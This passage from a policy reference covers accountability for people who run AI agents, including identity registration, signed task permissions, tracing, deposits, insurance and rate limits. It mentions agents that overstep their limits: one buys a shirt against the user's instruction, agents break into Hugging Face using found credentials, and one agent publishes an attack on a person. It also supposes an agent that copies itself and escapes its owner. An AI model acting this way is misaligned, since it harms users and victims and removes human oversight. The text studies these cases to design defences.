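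A separate identity platform went live on Alibaba Cloud's website by October. According to IT168's *阿里云联合中国互联网络信息中心推出国内首个智能体可信基础设施平台* (2026), it uses the domain name system, which websites use for their addresses, along with digital certificates and a tamper-proof log of registrations. Agents can use it to verify each other before exchanging data. Identifiers are in use, but the number issued doesn't measure how often anyone has used them to trace a misused agent.

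### Proof of what the user allowed

An identifier does not show whether a user approved a particular act. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway. The shop has a valid order from the user's account, the agent's provider has a record of the instruction not to buy, and the payment company has a record of the charge. All three records are accurate, but nothing links the charge to the instruction.

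One cause is standing permission. Many websites use OAuth, a system that gives an application a token so that it can use an account without the password. A token that the user approved weeks ago can still let an agent make a purchase today, whatever the user has just told the agent.

Luitel proposes signed permission for each task instead. The agent's provider turns the user's request into limits that software can check, such as "search for 15 minutes, no purchase", and the user approves them. The provider then digitally signs a record that links the user's account, the agent and the task, so the shop can confirm who issued the record and that nobody has changed it. The shop checks the limits before taking payment, and every company involved stores the same task number. If the agent passes work to another agent, the limits and the number go with it.

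Payment mandates apply this idea to purchases by recording what a user has allowed an agent to buy. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) can record the user's approved limits and what each company saw. It does not determine who bears the loss in a dispute or how long companies must keep the evidence.

American rules are further behind. A Senate bill introduced in July 2026, the AI AGENT Act, would generally require agents authorised to act for users to keep records of what they do. It would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to find or develop standards for proving delegation. Luitel notes that the bill would not expressly require companies to link their records. In a draft paper from February, NIST proposed starting with agents inside organisations and excluding those from untrusted outside sources. That is a reasonable start, but it omits most of the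 agents a concealed principal would use.

Signed permission can also start with a verified person instead of a provider's account. A paper by He and colleagues reviews research proposals that add agent credentials and chains of delegation to existing login systems. It also describes commercial products that link every agent to a human or corporate sponsor. The company running such a system knows who the sponsor is, which He and colleagues' own Chinese scheme tries to avoid.

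### Splitting a name between two agencies

The Chinese scheme described at the start of this reference splits the information needed to identify an operator between the Ministry of Public Security and the State Information Center. Suppose a woman wants her agent to order supplies without telling every shop who she is.

She first proves her identity to the ministry, which checks her face and confirms that she is a live person. It sends the Center a confirmation and a reference number, but not her name. The Center always receives the same number for her, while any other organisation would get a different one. The Center then gives her a digital identifier.

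Next she installs software from the Center on her own computer and links her agent. The agent keeps a private key, and she registers the matching public key with the Center. The Center then issues a credential that connects her identifier to the agent's key. She can link more agents without another face check.

When the agent places an order with a shop that requires accountability, it uses the credential to create a new proof that a verified person runs it. The shop checks the proof and keeps a record, but does not learn her name or reference number.

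If the agent cheats the shop, the legal authorities can get the agent's identifier from that record. They need it for the two orders described earlier, first to the Center and then to the ministry.

| Party | What it can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | The woman's name and reference number | Her agents |
| State Information Center | Her reference number and agents | Her name |
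| Shop | The agent's identifier and proof | Her name and reference number |
| Legal authority, after both orders | The agent and her name | |

Companies can use the scheme too, but they prove their identity through the national business register. Subagents that share the original agent's software also share its key, so a trace cannot show which of them acted.

He and colleagues described the system in July 2026 as built and due to launch between July and September. There seems to be no public confirmation of the launch, and they had no deployment data. They say using the system is voluntary under current law. An operator who plans a fraud can therefore leave an agent unregistered, and will do so unless the shops and banks the agent has to use refuse unregistered agents. Break-ins like the one at Hugging Face would leave no proof to trace, because the agents did not ask for permission.

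### Stolen and rented credentials

Tracing through a planted signal has an advantage when agents use stolen logins, because it links the text to the model regardless of which accounts the agents used. At Hugging Face, this could have kept the trace from leading to the users whose credentials the agents had found.

But if the thief has also stolen a customer's account with the model vendor, the search will lead to that customer. The vendor can still stop the session, and its records of where the requests came from may help investigators continue the search. A match should therefore lead to an inquiry into who was using the account, but it doesn't justify punishing the owner on its own.

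Signed credentials have the same weakness. A signature proves that someone used the right key, but it doesn't prove that the key's owner was in control. The Chinese scheme can cancel a stolen credential, so that services that check it reject the agent's next request, but only after somebody notices the theft. Granting permission for only a single task limits the damage. For example, a thief who steals a 15-minute permission to search for shirts cannot use it to buy anything.

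Renting is harder to stop than theft because the owner agrees to it and won't report it. A straw principal, someone recruited to pass the identity check for another person, could earn a fee this way. He and his colleagues expect such renting to happen, noting that every system of real-name registration has produced a black market in verified accounts. They give no prices or estimates of the market's size.

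The single face check also makes it cheap to rent an identity. If someone charges $500 to lend theirs and the renter links 1,000 agents to it, each agent costs 50 cents. Requiring another check for every new agent would raise that cost but annoy honest people who run many agents. A limit on agents per person, with exceptions for those who can explain why they need more, would burden them less.

The Center could also look for people with an implausible number of agents, because it sees the same reference number behind all of a person's agents. A director of hundreds of companies can arouse suspicion in the same way. He et al. discuss this ability to link a person's agents only as a privacy risk, but it may be the scheme's best defence against rented identities. It would not catch someone who lends their name to a single agent.

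Verification is still useful when the verified person is only a front. A principal who could otherwise have used software alone must then recruit a person, who may refuse, demand more money or talk to the police.

### Privacy and its price

Many people have good reasons not to be identified through their agents. Flanagan mentions someone who needs help with websites because of a disability, and a contractor looking for new work without telling current clients. An agent's instructions can reveal more than a browsing history. A list of airline websites suggests that someone is travelling, but the instructions might show that they have a medical condition and are flying to a job interview their employer doesn't know about. If an agent gives every service the same identifier, the services can combine their data about the person using it.

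An agent can partly protect its user's identity by proving its authority without giving a name and by using identifiers that expire. Luitel proposes short-lived task numbers that only the companies involved can see. The Chinese scheme withholds the name but keeps each agent's public identifier the same everywhere, so shops could pool their records on an agent. If the agent books appointments for a single household, those records would soon identify the household.

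The more serious objection concerns the state. He and colleagues set out the case against their own system: it registers people by their faces, relies on rules rather than technology to prevent improper traces, and lets government agencies request that a person's agents be cut off. The system does not tell people that they have been traced. The researchers reply that registration is voluntary, businesses never receive names, and neither agency can identify anyone alone. The two orders may also leave two records.

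No single body can currently compare those two records to look for abuse, because it would need both halves of the secret. He and his colleagues accept that the scheme is defensible only where courts actually restrain the authorities, and they decline to say whether courts in China do. Their reply is therefore convincing about businesses but weak about the state.

Cryptography could offer stronger protection by splitting the key needed to reveal a name among several independent parties, so that no trace would be possible until enough of them agreed. He and colleagues concede that this would resist abuse better than their design, but they object that managing the keys nationally would be difficult and that the state would probably appoint the keyholders anyway. In a country with independent courts and regulators, the extra protection could be worth the trouble.

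A European alternative lets people keep their credentials in a digital wallet and choose what to disclose. This gives the state less power, but a dishonest operator can refuse to disclose anything. The Chinese scheme can also fail victims, because a person cheated by an agent cannot find out whom to sue unless the authorities agree to start a trace.

Signal-based tracing requires no registration, and the requesting authority does not see unrelated sessions. But vendors have to keep records of what their customers' agents read. A government could also use the method to find people who have done no harm, for example by marking a page about a protest and asking vendors whose agents opened it. Chocron and colleagues would have vendors accept only authenticated requests with a legitimate basis, and limit and log those requests. The law should also require evidence of a specific harm before a search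 begins, and further evidence before a vendor names anyone, because most accounts on a long list of matches will belong to innocent customers.

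## Which remedies still work when agents act at machine speed?

Threatening to punish the front does nothing when the front is an AI agent. Letting a gatekeeper refuse an act before it happens still helps, and so does making the principal put up money in advance. But both remedies work only when the agent has to get past a gatekeeper to do what its principal wants.

In the table below, "evidence" means that someone has measured the remedy's results, even if they are weak or mixed. "Inference" means reasoning from how the remedy works. Nobody seems to have tried deposits or compulsory insurance on human fronts, so the verdict on them comes from oil drilling, where *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) measured the effect of an insurance requirement.

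| Remedy | Depends on | Against human fronts | Against AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing fronts | A front who fears punishment | Inference: deters some people, though nobody knows how many | Inference: no effect on software, some on people who lend it a name |
| Public warnings | A front who does not know the risk | Inference: useful for people who do not know that fronting is a crime | Inference: no effect on software, some on the people it hires |
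| Stings | A gatekeeper who fears getting caught | Evidence: a large fall in new crime guns in Chicago, no significant change in Gary | Inference: should work on careless vendors and marketplaces |
| Gatekeeper duties | A gatekeeper who can refuse | Evidence: far fewer crime guns from shops that agreed to stricter sales practices | Inference: strong where software checks every act and there is no way round |
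| Purchase limits | A scarce supply of fronts | Evidence: mixed, with relatively fewer crime guns reaching the Northeast from Virginia but no effect within states | Inference: useful only if the limit attaches to a verified person |
| Holds | Time to investigate | Evidence: weak, from one British payment firm | Inference: useful for payments if staff can keep up |
| Registers | A record of the real principal | Evidence: mixed, with a relative fall in British property purchases but no overall effect on American ones | Inference: weak unless gatekeepers refuse unregistered agents |
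| Tracing | Records, and time to search them | Evidence: gun traces usually stop at the first buyer | Evidence: good results in laboratory tests, but no test yet on a real vendor's logs |
| Strict liability | A principal or company that victims can find and that can pay | Evidence: scam losses fell after British payment firms had to reimburse victims | Inference: works on known companies, not on hidden principals |
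| Deposits or insurance | Money set aside before the harm | Evidence from oil drilling: small firms did less environmental damage | Inference: should work for acts that need a gatekeeper's permission |

### Pricing an agent out

Harsher penalties for fronts stop working when the front is an agent, as the model from the start of this reference shows. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the principal's penalty for an act, *S*, is $100,000, and that the authorities have a 10% chance of detecting the act (*p*) and then a 20% chance of getting from the front to the principal (*q*). A principal who acts in person expects to lose $10,000, and using a front reduces that by $8,000. A person who faces a $50,000 penalty, *F*, for acting as the front wants more than $5,000 for taking the risk, so the two can agree on a fee between $5,000 and $8,000. Raising *F* raises the fee a person wants, but an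 agent still costs $5 to run.

| Situation | What a front is worth | Least a person would take | Cost of using an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $8,000 | $5,000 | $5 |
| *F* rises to $90,000 | $8,000 | $9,000 | $5 |
| *q* also rises to 95% | $500 | $9,000 | $5 |
| Agents also need a $5,000 deposit | $500 | $9,000 | $505 |
| *q* falls back to 20% and the deposit rises to $80,000 | $8,000 | $9,000 | $8,005 |

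The $90,000 penalty stops the use of a person as a front but not the use of an agent, which was already cheaper. Better tracing helps much more, because a front is worth only $500 if investigators get past it 95% of the time. But that is still a hundred times the agent's $5 cost. Tracing alone would have to succeed 99.95% of the time before an agent stopped being worth using.

In the last two rows, the principal loses the deposit if the authorities detect the act, even if they never find out who paid it. A $5,000 deposit adds $500 to the expected cost of using the agent, which is just enough to close the gap. If tracing works only 20% of the time, the deposit has to be $80,000. More exactly, the deposit must exceed (1 − *q*)*S* − *w*/*p*, where *w* is the agent's running cost, so both figures could be $50 lower. If the authorities could never trace anyone, the deposit would have to be about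 as large as the penalty.

Closing the gap means that using an agent is no cheaper than acting in person, but a principal who expects to gain more than $10,000 may still commit the crime.

A tax on each act would be a poor substitute for a deposit. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), a proposal for controlling markets in which AI agents trade with one another, suggests small taxes on their dealings to discourage spam. A one-cent tax could stop a scam that earns less than a cent per message. But to replace the $80,000 deposit in the example, the tax would have to be about $8,000 per act. Honest users would have to pay it too, but they would get a deposit back.

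### Ten days or one hour

Suppose an agent places 200 fraudulent orders an hour and investigators need ten days to stop it. By then it has placed 48,000. A limit of 20 orders a day would cut the total to 200, the same number as if investigators had stopped the unlimited agent after one hour.

Fraud spread over many orders is easier to notice than to trace and stop. If each order has an independent 10% chance of detection, the chance that the first 200 all escape notice is less than one in a billion. Someone must then work out which other orders to block and who is behind them. After the Hugging Face break-in, the trace took a week even though the operator had not meant to hide.

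Limiting the number of orders also makes it more practical to hold them for review. If staff need five minutes to review each order, 48,000 orders take 4,000 hours and 200 take about 17. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends cancellation periods for high-value agreements between agents, but warns that they allow people to undo a bad agreement "only at human speed".

Gatekeepers can save staff time by holding only the acts they cannot easily reverse. A bank could let an agent pay the usual electricity bill at once but hold the agent's first transfer to a stranger. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) makes a similar distinction for chains of agents, letting software reassign a failed task if it is reversible but requiring the software to stop or call a person if the task is critical and irreversible.

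*Distributional AGI Safety* also proposes automatic circuit breakers for cases where people would react too late. These breakers would slow down a suspiciously fast agent or, in serious cases, pause all non-essential activity while someone looked for the cause.

Delay weakens deposits too. If a single $5,000 deposit covers everything the agent does before somebody stops it, the principal risks $25 per order if the agent places 200 orders, but only about 10 cents per order if it places 48,000. The deposit therefore has to grow with the number and value of the acts it covers, or a limit has to keep that number small.

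### Limiting people, not agents

The principal could easily avoid a limit on each agent by running 240 copies, each placing 200 orders over the ten days, for the same total of 48,000. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a paper on AI agents and blockchains, points out that operators can duplicate an agent's abilities at almost no cost. Biometric checks can stop a person from registering twice, but they don't work on programs, which have no bodies.

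The limit therefore has to attach to a verified person. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) describes a way to do this without telling websites who that person is. The method uses the digital identity wallets that every EU member state must offer its residents by December 2026.

Suppose a woman wants an agent to browse for her. Her wallet first proves to a registered issuer that she holds a state identity credential. The issuer then signs a fixed number of digital tokens for her without seeing them. When the agent visits a site, it hands over one token and can make as many requests as the site allows per session. The token shows that some verified person is behind the visit, but not whether the visitor is a person or an agent. Either way, the visit uses up one of her tokens.

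Porcelli acknowledges several weaknesses, including that today's wallets let someone create several pseudonyms with the same issuer and collect a full set of tokens for each. The EU plans to limit this, but the current technical design does not support such a limit.

The limit also applies to each site separately, so an agent allowed to place 200 orders at one shop could still place 48,000 across 240 shops. Such limits will therefore work better at banks and other gatekeepers that a fraudster cannot easily replace.

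The tokens also don't raise *q*, because neither the site nor the issuer can link a token to its owner. The Chinese identity scheme could limit an agent's activity and trace its user, but it gives the state much more power.

People can also rent out their tokens. Porcelli notes that "puppeteers" rented the keys of people who had joined Idena, an earlier system for proving that a user is human. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) warns that quotas work only to the extent that nobody can resell or share the credentials, or use automated agents to generate them.

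But a principal who has to rent tokens is in a weaker position than one who can copy an agent. Placing 48,000 orders at one shop in ten days now takes 240 people, and punishment and public warnings could deter some of them.

Whether a daily limit is workable depends on which acts it counts. Twenty orders a day would be plenty for most households, but an agent that could view only 20 web pages a day would be useless. A sensible limit would cover acts such as opening accounts and paying new recipients, and businesses could apply for a higher one.

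### Deposits that pay out automatically

*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes that an agent place a bond in escrow before it accepts high-consequence work. If an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the money would go to the injured party or to an insurance pool. The scheme would depend on the overseer's judgement, and malice is hard to establish from a record of what a program did.

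Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) built a narrower system that does not have to judge intent (*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*). An agent's provider makes specific promises, for example that the agent will email only people on a list, and deposits money to back them. Software records each action and sends the customer a signed digital fingerprint of the record so far, which would expose any later change to those entries.

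A customer who suspects a broken promise posts a bond and files a claim. The provider has three days to give the record to an independent verifier. If the record shows a violation, is missing, or has been altered, the customer receives a payout and gets the bond back. Otherwise the provider keeps the bond.

In tests on three sets of tasks, the system detected violations in 63.6% of the runs that contained them, with a false-positive rate of 6.7%. When the researchers changed the agents to record permissions and other important facts in a standard form, the detection rate rose to 79.8% and the false-positive rate to 7.4%. With a false-positive rate of 7.4%, a customer who filed claims at random against honest agents would make money unless the bond was at least 8% of the payout.

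The system protects an agent's customers but not strangers, who are often the victims of a front. Only someone who took part in a session and registered as a claimant can file a claim, so Scott Shambaugh could not have filed one for the attack on him. Hua and colleagues also assume that the provider installs the recording software correctly, which a fraudster would have no reason to do. A bank or marketplace could solve both problems by holding the deposit itself, recording the agent's acts on its own systems and letting outsiders file claims.

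Customer ratings cannot replace a deposit. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) model an agent that attracts more business as its reputation improves. The more money customers entrust to it, the more it can steal at once. If new identities are easy to create, the operator can then start again under another name.

A deposit makes this less attractive, but Gatta and colleagues point out that it also makes honest work more expensive. At 5% interest, tying up $80,000 costs an honest operator $4,000 a year, while tying up $5,000 costs $250. Better tracing allowed the smaller deposit in the earlier example, so it would benefit honest operators too.

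Governments may also set deposits too low. American regulators require oil companies to post bonds for cleaning up their wells. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* reports that the bonds fall far short of the estimated $151.3 billion cleanup cost, and that regulators have not located many abandoned wells.

### Compulsory insurance and operators who cannot pay

An operator who cannot spare $80,000 may still be able to afford an insurance premium. The best evidence that compulsory insurance changes behaviour comes from Texas. Small oil and gas companies there could risk environmental damage they could not pay for, because bankruptcy limited their losses. According to the American Economic Association, a 2001 law required drillers to insure against damage beyond their own assets, and their premiums depended partly on their safety records.

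Boomhower found that small firms' environmental outcomes improved substantially and their production fell. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. A thinly funded company that runs AI agents has much the same incentives as those small drillers. The A-corps that Arbel and colleagues propose would need a similar rule to stop an owner from leaving only $50 in the company's account.

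But agents may be harder to insure than oil wells. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that compulsory insurance tends to make people more careful if the insurer can observe their precautions, and less careful if it cannot. James Li, an actuary, writes in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that agents' thin audit trails and unpredictable behavior make the risk hard to price. Any insurance requirement should therefore include a duty to keep records.

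Insurers are only starting to address this risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that most of it is unpriced in existing policies. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risks adequately. But in another survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

Separate insurance for AI agents is starting to appear. In November 2026 the insurer Cowbell announced a policy for smaller American businesses whose agents act on their behalf (Insurance Journal, *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs*, 2026). It covers situations that standard policies increasingly exclude (Rosanes, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*, 2026). Premiums may also change. The insurance broker Lockton has warned that human safeguards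 become less effective when agents make transactions on their own (Snape, *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*, 2026).

Ordinary insurance will not deter a principal who means to do harm, because nobody insures a crime the customer is planning. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) states that "insurers will never replace the police." A law could instead make the insurer pay the victim first and then let it try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes this kind of recovery. An insurer that might have to pay for a customer's crimes would want to know exactly who the customer was, so it would become another gatekeeper.

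*The Agent Economy* also proposes relying less on the liability of an agent's human sponsor as insurance and deposits develop. This would be a mistake while principals can still hide, because someone who planned a large fraud might lose only the deposit.

Critics often object that deposits and compulsory insurance exclude honest people with little money, and Shavell recognises this drawback. Kim and Koh, in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, argue that excluding everyone who could not pay for the damage can still be best if people control how much harm an accident does rather than how likely it is. Operators of fast agents have considerable control over the amount of harm, because they choose how many acts an agent may carry out before somebody checks.

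But the cover requirement should not exclude every small operator when a limit on what an agent can do would keep the harm small. An agent that can place only 20 small orders a day needs little cover. The requirement should rise with the number and size of the acts an operator wants to allow.

### When gatekeepers refuse too much

If gatekeepers have to pay for the dishonest agents they let through, they may turn away honest ones as well, just as British banks may close the accounts of honest customers who look like money mules. A disabled person who relies on an agent to use websites could lose access to many services at once.

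*Delegation Rights* (2026) would also make platforms responsible for excluding agents arbitrarily or using security as an excuse to favour their own services. A platform that turned away a certified agent would have to give a reason and keep a record of it. In return, providers of high-risk agents might have to buy insurance or post a bond before certification.

This would give honest users a remedy, but a small shop could face claims from both fraud victims and rejected users. It would be fairer to give such shops a standard set of checks and protect those that followed them. A gatekeeper with doubts could also ask for a deposit or impose a lower limit instead of refusing.

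A regulator could run stings in which its own AI agents send gatekeepers a mixture of honest and suspicious requests, then count how many honest ones are refused and how many suspicious ones get through. Findley and colleagues ran a similar test by email on sellers of shell companies, and agents would make such tests cheap enough to repeat every month.

### Open-weight models and lax jurisdictions

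An operator who runs an open-weight model on their own computers creates no vendor records and may be able to remove the model's safeguards. This is a problem for any law that relies on vendors, including the AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced in October 2026. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that the bill would make both operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking by AI agents.

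A proposed US Senate bill would make developers liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that the agent could hack, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). But the developer of an open-weight model could argue that its precautions were reasonable until someone else removed them.

Banning open-weight models would also take them away from defenders. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban them. Some of these companies have a commercial interest in open models, but Hugging Face's use of one to analyse the July attack supports their argument about defence.

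A better response is to place the duty on whoever controls the resource the agent is trying to obtain. A bank can hold a payment, limit a customer or ask for a deposit no matter which model the agent uses. This does not help when an agent breaks into a computer or uses its own website to publish an attack, because neither act needs a gatekeeper's permission. Victims then have to rely on tracing the agent to whoever is responsible, and on liability if the trace succeeds. Lopez (2026) points out in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* that California was able to sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in on 16 November 2026 because it knew the agents were OpenAI's.

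Lopez also imagines an agent that copies itself to a rented server, controls its own cryptocurrency and no longer has an owner. Nobody has documented such a case. There would be no person to hold liable, but a shop or bank could still demand a deposit from the agent and keep it if the agent cheated.

Operators can also move to countries with weaker rules, much as some scams seem to have moved to international payments, which Britain's reimbursement rule does not cover. But moving abroad helps less if the principal needs something that a gatekeeper at home controls. Avalon, for example, needed an American broker.

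Money is harder to protect this way because a thief needs only one careless payment firm somewhere in the world to receive it. Banks could put longer holds on first-time transfers to countries without comparable rules, but this would also delay honest customers who send money to family there.
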